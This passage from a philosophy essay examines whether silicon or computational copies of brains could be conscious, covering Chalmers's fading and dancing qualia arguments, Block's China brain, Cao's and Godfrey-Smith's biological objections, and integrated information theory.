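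He may need to do this to answer another of Hauser's points, that if a cat's failure to pass for a person does not count against its having a mind, neither should a computer's. The obvious reply is that a cat, unlike a computer, has a brain much like ours and shares ancestors with us. Harnad would not need this reply if he compared a robot cat with real cats, perhaps with other cats as judges, because a robot that failed would then have failed to pass for a cat rather than for a person.

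A computer that nobody designed to imitate an animal has no such original, and neither would a creature from another planet. Schweizer says his test isn't species-centric, because Martians with their own language and culture would already have passed it. But it does favor species that talk, so Martian animals without a language would fail it, as cats do. T3 could show whether a robot copy behaved like one of these animals, but not whether the animal itself had a mind.

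## A brain replaced neuron by neuron

Harnad's three T4 friends have synthetic brains that work like ours. David Chalmers thinks that someone with such a brain would feel exactly what we feel if the match were fine enough. According to his principle of organizational invariance, set out in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), if a system has experiences, then any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation has the same experiences, whatever it is made of.

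A description of a system's functional organisation in this sense lists its parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs. *Troubles with Functionalism* (Block, 1978) gives the example of a machine that sells a Coke for ten cents and accepts five-cent and ten-cent coins.

| Coin | If the machine is in state 1 | If the machine is in state 2 |
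|---|---|---|
| Five cents | Gives nothing and moves to state 2 | Gives a Coke and moves to state 1 |
| Ten cents | Gives a Coke and stays in state 1 | Gives a Coke and five cents, and moves to state 1 |

State 2 is whatever state the machine is in when it has received five cents and given nothing back. It might be the position of a lever, an electric charge, or what a child hiding inside remembers. At this level of detail, the machine's organisation is the same in each case. When Chalmers describes a brain's organisation, he usually treats neurons as the parts.

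### Fading qualia

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the throb of a headache. Suppose Chalmers is wrong, and a silicon copy of your brain with the same organisation would have no qualia. Now suppose surgeons turn your brain into that copy in small steps.

The surgeons begin by replacing one neuron with a chip that responds to the same inputs with the same outputs. The chip has converters that translate electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and back. When the surgeons replace a neighbouring neuron, they can remove the converters between the two chips and connect them directly. They continue until no neurons are left. Because your organisation never changes, you keep talking and behaving just as you would have without the operation.

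By assumption, you had experiences at the start and have none at the end, so they must have vanished suddenly or faded.

If your experience vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron out of about 100 billion would take you from a full field of experience to none. The surgeons could then switch your experience on and off by swapping that neuron with its chip. They could even repeat the procedure inside the neuron until they found a few molecules on which all your experience depended. Chalmers finds this very implausible, because no known fundamental law of nature contains such a sudden jump.

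If your experiences faded as your neurons were replaced, at some stage they would be faint but not yet gone. Chalmers imagines a person at this stage, Joe, at a basketball game. Joe talks about the bright red and yellow uniforms, but he experiences only a tepid pink and a murky brown. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only a mild twinge. He is conscious and rational, yet wrong about nearly everything he experiences.

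People are sometimes badly wrong about their own experience, as when patients who have gone blind insist that they can see. But something has impaired these patients' ability to form beliefs, while Joe reasons as well as you do. When people fall asleep, their abilities fade along with their experience, whereas Joe can still sort every shade of red. Chalmers concludes that people like Joe almost certainly could not exist, so your experiences would neither vanish nor fade, and the silicon copy would feel what you feel.

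Philosophers had discussed such replacements before. *Against Neural Chauvinism* (Cuda 1985) quotes Searle's view that a device which copied only the pattern of a brain's firing would lack the brain's power to produce mental states. Searle later imagined a patient who realises during the operation that she is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears her own voice calmly telling the doctors that she sees a red object.

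Chalmers answers that this wish to cry out has nowhere to occur. The remaining neurons are doing what they would have done anyway, and Searle would hardly attribute the wish to the chips. This is a good answer to the story of the trapped patient, but it does not rule out a patient like Joe, who has no idea that anything is wrong.

In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen tries to avoid the choice between fading and vanishing. He assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries, as baldness does, and that experience depends on a large pattern of brain activity as a whole, so that replacing some neurons does not remove individual colours or sounds. Your experiences might then stay rich until it became unclear whether you were conscious at all, so you would never be both definitely conscious and definitely mistaken about them.

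This proposal does not explain why silicon would affect the pattern. But Mogensen only needs to weaken the argument that it could not, and he gives a reasonable description of how consciousness might end without producing anyone like Joe.

Chalmers relies on the fact that rational, conscious beings can usually judge their own experiences correctly, but every such being we know of has a brain made of neurons. Someone who suspects that neurons matter has little reason to assume the same of Joe, whose brain is half silicon, especially since the chips would make him say the same things whether or not they were true.

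### Dancing qualia

Even if the silicon copy had experiences, they might differ from yours. It might experience blue when you experience red, and still call the colour "red". Chalmers needs another argument to rule this out, because a gradual change from red to blue would not make anyone as badly mistaken as Joe. The person in between would still have vivid experiences and could still tell colours apart.

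The replacement happens in ten stages, each covering a tenth of the brain. Red and blue are too different to be linked by ten steps that are each too small to notice, so at least one stage must change the experience noticeably. Surgeons build the silicon circuit for that stage, install it in your head beside the neurons it copies, and add a switch that connects either the circuit or the neurons to the rest of your brain.

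You look at an apple while somebody flips the switch back and forth, and your experience of its colour alternates between red and, say, blue. Even paying full attention, you notice no change, because the rest of your brain receives the same signals from either circuit. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading. He allows that the argument permits very slight differences, such as between two similar shades of dark red.

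He adds that if materials mattered, our own qualia might be dancing now, since our neurons keep replacing their molecules while doing the same job. But the new molecules are mostly of the same kinds as the old, so someone who thinks that experience depends on biochemistry would not expect experience to change.

Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima, in *Let's Dance!*, accuse Chalmers of equivocation, which means using an expression in two senses as if it had one. One word that might have a double meaning here is "notice". Noticing a change could mean forming a judgement that can affect what you say, which the experiment prevents by design. It could also mean that things feel different from one moment to the next, in which case you do notice, by assumption. Chalmers can reply that he finds it incredible that feeling and judgement could be so completely disconnected. That fairly describes what someone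 who rejects his view must accept, but it is not a proof, and he does not claim to have one.

Block argues more generally that even if new hardware did not change behavior, one could not conclude that experience stayed the same without assuming the point at issue. Godfrey-Smith (2023) more or less endorses this argument in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*.

### Sufficient but perhaps not necessary

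Chalmers argues that the same fine-grained organisation is sufficient for the same experience, but he does not say that it is necessary. An octopus's brain and whatever controls a T3 robot are both organised very differently from a human brain, so organizational invariance implies nothing about whether the octopus or the robot feels pain.

The principle also does not imply that silicon could take the place of neurons. Mogensen points out that it could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to have the required organisation. In that case, there could be no silicon brains for the principle to apply to.

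Chalmers also thinks that this organisation suffices for consciousness by natural law, not by logic. He thinks we can coherently imagine a zombie that has your organisation but no consciousness, but that the laws of nature would not allow one to exist.

If the argument works for chips, it should work for stranger replacements. Chalmers imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person who does the neuron's job. These people then take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of the state of each part, until one clerk does all the work. He accepts that the whole system would have your experiences, although the clerk would not share them. This conclusion supports the systems reply to Searle, but the clerk has to keep track of an entire brain, whereas Searle's rule book only has to produce good letters. The argument gives no support to a program that matches a person's letters but not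 the finer workings of their brain.

### A nation acting as a brain

Chalmers requires a functional description detailed enough to determine everything a system is disposed to do. He thinks that describing individual neurons is probably detailed enough, and that a coarser description might be too. Block argued in 1978 that functionalists would have trouble choosing any level of detail, because coarse descriptions attribute minds to things that lack them ("liberalism") and fine ones deny minds to creatures that have them ("chauvinism").

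In his best-known example of liberalism, Block imagines that a billion people in China agree to act out your mind for an hour. Two-way radios connect them to an artificial body, and satellites display a letter for everyone to see. Each person has one simple task. For instance, when the letter is G and input 17 arrives, one person sends output 191 and changes the letter to M. Together they carry out a table like the drinks machine's, except that it describes you. A functionalist who thought the table was enough for a mind would have to say that the nation itself could be in pain, apart from any pain its citizens felt.

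The nation is much too small if the table has to be detailed. Thirty neurons that can each be firing or silent have

2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824

possible combined states, and the table needs at least one entry for each. A billion people could barely act out 30 neurons in this way. If each person instead imitated one neuron, as in Chalmers's version, a billion people could act out a billion neurons, but that would still be only about a hundredth of a human brain. Block needs the example only to be possible in principle, so he could add more people.

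The nation would also be slow. If each step took a second instead of a millisecond, the nation would need an hour to do what your brain does in 3.6 seconds. Block doubts that this matters, because we might meet creatures that seemed motionless until we watched them in time-lapse films and saw that they were talking to each other.

Chalmers answers that it is just as surprising that a mass of neurons can feel anything. Block anticipated this reply and points out that we already know that brains can have experiences, but do not know that nations can. He adds that the nation's artificial body screams because its designers built it to scream when you would, so we can explain the screams without supposing that anything hurts.

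Block does not object to every system with people inside it. In another example, tiny aliens build spaceships the size of electrons and protons and fly them so that they behave exactly like ordinary matter. You move to their part of the universe, eat the food that grows there, and after a few years consist mostly of spaceships. Block thinks you would still feel pain, since the electrical and chemical processes at your synapses would work as before. For him, the level of the substitution matters. Changing what lies beneath the chemistry seems harmless, but replacing the chemistry itself gives us some reason for doubt.

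### Martians and the economy of Bolivia

A functionalist could exclude the nation by requiring a match in the finer details of human psychology. Block then imagines Martians who enjoy our films, write novels we like and trade with us. Psychologists discover that Martian minds work very differently from ours. For example, Martians remember much less than we do and calculate more instead. It would be chauvinist to conclude from this that Martians never enjoy or want anything.

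The choice of inputs and outputs causes the same trouble. Describing outputs as movements of arms and legs excludes intelligent snakes, and describing them as nerve impulses excludes machines. But if we require only that a system have some inputs and outputs, we include far too many systems. For example, a rich man might manipulate Bolivia's economy until its credits, debits and growth rates followed the same table as his own mind. Block takes it as certain that the economy would not have a mind.

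Chalmers avoids chauvinism because he claims only that the right functional organisation is sufficient for consciousness, which does not deny minds to systems unlike us. His principle could still be too liberal, and he accepts that a suitably organised population would be conscious. Anyone who wants a test that can also exclude candidates needs more than his principle, and has to answer Block's objection about Martians.

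### Comparing minds and brains at the same grain

Many philosophers reject chauvinism because they believe in multiple realization, the idea that different physical states can each amount to the same mental state. For instance, they often say that people and octopuses both get hungry although their brains are very different.

Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, argue that this comparison of octopuses and humans uses two different grains, or levels of detail. It defines hunger very coarsely, as anything that makes an animal look for food, but compares the brains in fine detail. An octopus's hunger also differs from ours in the details, since the octopus wants different food and looks for it in different ways, and the brains may have a good deal in common when described coarsely. The evidence for multiple realization looks much weaker if we describe hunger and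 brains at the same grain.

Neuroscientists compare brains coarsely enough to find the same areas in different species. In the early twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann mapped 47 areas in the human brain and used the same numbers for what he took to be the corresponding areas in other mammals. He studied 55 species in all. Later researchers distinguished 32 areas involved in vision in macaque monkeys, largely to understand human vision. According to Bechtel and Mundale, such comparisons would make little sense if each species produced the same mental abilities in its own way.

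This is good evidence about monkeys and people, who share ancestors and most of their anatomy. It is much weaker evidence about octopuses and no evidence about silicon, and Bechtel and Mundale limit their claim to organic life. Their criticism also doesn't apply to Chalmers's thought experiment, because he describes the neurons and the chips at the same grain. His critics have to ask instead whether chips could match neurons at that grain.

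### Everything a neuron does

In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao (2022) argues that brain cells do much more than fire, and that each additional function limits what could replace them. She questions whether very different materials could ever share a brain's organization, but she does not deny organizational invariance.

If a cortical neuron's only function is to turn incoming pulses into outgoing ones, almost anything could replace it, including a person with a radio. If it has to respond within about a millisecond, a person is too slow. A neuron also changes with use, so the same input can have a different effect tomorrow, and a chip with fixed rules would start responding incorrectly as soon as you learned something.

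Some of the neuron's signals are not pulses at all. Nitric oxide is a gas that passes straight through cell membranes, so it can affect cells that have no connection to the one that made it. If a piece of cortex has 100,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, gas that spreads a tenth of a millimetre in every direction reaches

(4/3) × π × 0.1³ × 100,000 ≈ 420 neurons.

A replacement would have to release the gas in the right amounts and respond to gas from other cells.

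ATP is harder to replace because it has two jobs. Cells use it as fuel, but neurons and astrocytes, star-shaped cells that help regulate synapses, also release it as a signal. It breaks down into adenosine, which also affects neurons. Caffeine keeps people awake by blocking some adenosine receptors. A chip that ran on electricity would need a separate supply of ATP to release, and would have to calculate how much a real neuron would have released. Using a related molecule, GTP, instead would cause new problems because it breaks down into guanosine. Cao notes that neurons have receptors for guanosine too, with effects that only partly overlap with adenosine's.

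The table starts with five possible substitutes and adds the functions one at a time.

| Function added to the list | Substitutes that remain |
|---|---|
| Turns incoming pulses into outgoing ones | Person with a radio, fixed chip, adaptable chip, adaptable chip with a store of chemicals, synthetic cell |
| Responds within about a millisecond | Fixed chip, adaptable chip, adaptable chip with a store of chemicals, synthetic cell |
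| Changes its responses with use | Adaptable chip, adaptable chip with a store of chemicals, synthetic cell |
| Releases and detects nitric oxide, ATP and adenosine | Adaptable chip with a store of chemicals, synthetic cell |
| Makes these substances for a lifetime from what the blood brings | Synthetic cell |

By the last row, the substitute is close to being a neuron. Cao compares this with trying to build a green brain. The brain's colour does nothing useful, and nobody thinks it matters to the mind, but a working green copy may still be impossible because there is probably no set of green materials that could do everything the brain does. She is more optimistic about narrow abilities such as recognising objects, which depend on fewer of the brain's functions.

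Chalmers's partial answer is that chips need chemical signals only where they meet living cells. Once the surgeons have replaced every neuron and astrocyte, no cell is left to detect adenosine, and the chips can send each other numbers instead. The last two rows would then matter only during the operation. But the finished brain would still have to calculate where each puff of gas would have gone and what it would have done. Cao warns that simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing. Whether chips could calculate fast enough depends on how many of these molecular details affect what neurons do, which biologists do not yet know.

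Chalmers also says that his principle would still hold even if silicon could not do a neuron's job, because it applies only to systems with the same organisation. This is correct, but it makes the principle less useful for judging whether real machines could feel.

### A millisecond here and there

Godfrey-Smith, who credits Cao with many of these ideas, denies that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate in different hardware makes sense. A chip might take a millisecond longer than a neuron, or two processes might be slightly less well synchronized, so the system would be similar to the original but not the same. As surgeons replace more neurons, these small differences accumulate and behavior changes slightly, so there is no guarantee that experience stays the same.

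Chalmers replied that neurons are noisy. A brain never does exactly the same thing twice, so a chip only has to stay within the neuron's range of possible responses.

Staying within a neuron's normal range on each signal may not be enough. Suppose a neuron takes 10 milliseconds on average to pass on a signal, with a standard deviation of 1 millisecond, and a chip always takes 10.5. Nobody could identify the chip from one signal. But in a chain, the neurons' random variations partly cancel out, while the chips' extra half millisecond adds up. A chain of 100 neurons would take about 1,000 milliseconds, give or take 10, and a chain of 100 chips would take 1,050, so a judge who timed both chains could easily tell them apart.

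Engineers could fix this by giving the chips' timing the same average and random variation as the neurons' timing. No timing measurement would then distinguish the chips from neurons.

Copying the way neurons change would be harder. A living neuron keeps altering itself as it works, so the rules it follows today partly depend on what it did yesterday. Godfrey-Smith, who had argued for the importance of metabolism in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), says in his reply to Chalmers that these changes compound over time, so comparing single operations misses their importance. Engineers would have to match both a neuron's rules and how they change. This seems very difficult, but Godfrey-Smith has not shown that it is impossible. He also admits that his point about grain does not by itself show that biological details matter to experience.

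### Computation as a working assumption

Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, used a much coarser standard than Chalmers's. Their working hypothesis was computational functionalism, the view that performing the right kind of computation is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. On that basis, they drew a list of indicators from scientific theories of consciousness and looked for them in AI systems.

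According to global workspace theory, one of these theories, information becomes conscious when a central store with limited capacity makes it available to many specialised processes at once. A system could have such a workspace without anything that corresponds to a neuron. Butlin and colleagues found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of 2023, but also no obvious technical barrier to building a system with the indicators. In 2025, many of the same researchers presented indicators as reasons to become more or less confident that a system is conscious, rather than as a test it could pass.

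The fading qualia argument gives this approach only limited support. If Chalmers is right, a neuron-by-neuron copy would be conscious because of its organisation, but a system that kept the workspace and lost most of the remaining organisation might not be. Justifying the claim that it would be conscious requires evidence that a particular theory has found the part that matters, and most of the evidence for such theories comes from people, whose brains have the rest of the organisation too.

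### Biological views

Anil Seth and Block both argued in 2025 that computation may not be enough for consciousness. In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism*, Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the present path, but would become more plausible if machines became more like brains or living things.

In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, Block distinguishes the computations in a brain from the biological mechanisms that carry them out. In the drinks machine, recording that five cents has been inserted is a computation, and the lever that does it is a mechanism. He argues that some of the biological mechanisms may be necessary for consciousness. A sophisticated AI may be a better candidate for consciousness than a simple animal if the computations matter most, but a worse one if the mechanisms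 do.

One mechanism Block has suggested is the constant switching between electrical signals within neurons and chemical signals between them. Godfrey-Smith offers a more ordinary explanation of why brains do this. A brain that relied on spreading chemicals would be slow, and one that relied on direct electrical connections would be fast but might not rewire easily through experience. All but very simple nervous systems may therefore need both kinds of signal. If so, every conscious animal could have this switching even if it isn't what makes any of them conscious.

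Godfrey-Smith puts more weight on large-scale rhythms of electrical activity. In one experiment he describes, researchers showed fruit flies a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates. Flies usually prefer large objects, and their brain activity mostly followed the large object's flicker. The researchers then taught the flies to associate the small object with reward by using light to activate a reward circuit in their brains. Afterwards the flies were more likely to attend to the small object, and a faster rhythm in their brains became synchronised with its flicker.

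The experiment links these rhythms to attention in an animal very unlike us, which is some reason to think they are important. It does not show that the fly feels anything, or that other kinds of hardware could not produce the same rhythms. Godfrey-Smith accepts that a conscious machine might not have to be alive or made of the same materials as us, but thinks it would need hardware very different from today's computers.

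Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru defend a position between these views and computational functionalism in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness* (2026). They accept that the brain computes, but say it does so in a special way that combines discrete events, such as firing, with continuous changes, such as shifting voltages and chemical concentrations. They also argue that the brain's large-scale and small-scale processes affect each other, so one cannot cleanly separate a program from the hardware, and that its limited energy supply shapes all these processes. If they are right, copying the computation would require copying much of the biology.

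Chalmers's argument challenges all these views. If a rhythm or a chemical affects what neurons do, it belongs to the brain's functional organisation, and a good enough copy has to reproduce its effects. If it has no such effects, removing it could change your experience without your ever being able to say so. A defender of biology can reply that no artificial system could reproduce all the effects, as Cao suspects, or accept that people like Joe are possible, as Block's objection allows. The first reply is a prediction about engineering that may be wrong. The second is harder to test, because Joe would report nothing unusual.

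### The same function from a different circuit

Supporters of integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, accept that two systems can do the same things and differ in consciousness. According to the theory, whatever a system computes, it is conscious to the extent that its physical parts affect one another as a single whole, in a way that cannot be reduced to the effects of separate pieces.

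Two lamps can illustrate the difference. Every second, each lamp takes on the state that the other was in a second before. One could build this with a wire from each lamp to the other. One could also connect both lamps to a small computer that looks up their current states in its memory and sets the next ones:

off, off → off, off
off, on → on, off
on, off → off, on
on, on → on, on

The lamps would flash in the same order, but in the second version neither lamp acts directly on the other. Someone could also change the memory and make the same hardware imitate a different pair of lamps.

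Findlay, Marshall, Albantakis and colleagues (2024) analysed a more complicated case in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*. They took a circuit of four units, each either on or off, and designed a simple computer with many more units that could simulate it exactly. By the theory's measure, the four units formed one integrated whole, but the computer broke up into many small pieces, each with very little integration, even when they programmed it to simulate something else. They conclude that a computer might simulate every neuron in a human brain without having the brain's experiences.

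This result is calculated from the theory, so it isn't evidence for the theory. The circuit and the computer go through equivalent states, so observing their behavior couldn't show whether either of them feels anything. The theory's supporters also have to accept cases like Joe's. On their view, if surgeons replaced your brain with an ordinary computer, one region at a time, your experience would change or disappear while you went on describing it as before.

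Supporters of integrated information theory might still accept a replacement in which each chip stood in for one neuron and physically acted on its neighbours as the neuron had. The pattern of causes could then survive, depending on how the chips worked inside. Chalmers and the theory's supporters agree that causal organisation matters but disagree about what counts as having it. Chalmers accepts the clerk and his written records, whereas integrated information theory would require the records to act on one another without the clerk.

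### The coarsest match that would be enough

All of these views imply that a molecule-for-molecule copy of your brain would be conscious. The table shows how much a copy could differ from your brain and still be conscious under each view.

| View | Coarsest match that would be enough for consciousness |
|---|---|
| Computational functionalism | The right computations, even if nothing corresponds to single neurons |
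| Organizational invariance (Chalmers) | The same organisation at a grain that settles what the system is disposed to do, probably that of neurons |
| Integrated information theory | The same pattern of cause and effect among physical parts, which a simulation on an ordinary computer would lack |
| Godfrey-Smith's view | A similar network with similar large-scale electrical activity, perhaps in other materials |
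| Block's suggestion of 2025 | The right computations, carried out by biological mechanisms that nobody has yet identified |
| Seth's view | Whatever properties of living things consciousness depends on, which may include being alive |

Harnad's T4 friends would satisfy Chalmers if their synthetic neurons did everything that affects behavior. Block and Seth would want to know what the neurons were made of and how they worked. The T3 friends, whose insides are unlike ours, could meet the standard in the first row if they performed the right computations, but we could not tell whether they did, even after forty years of friendship.
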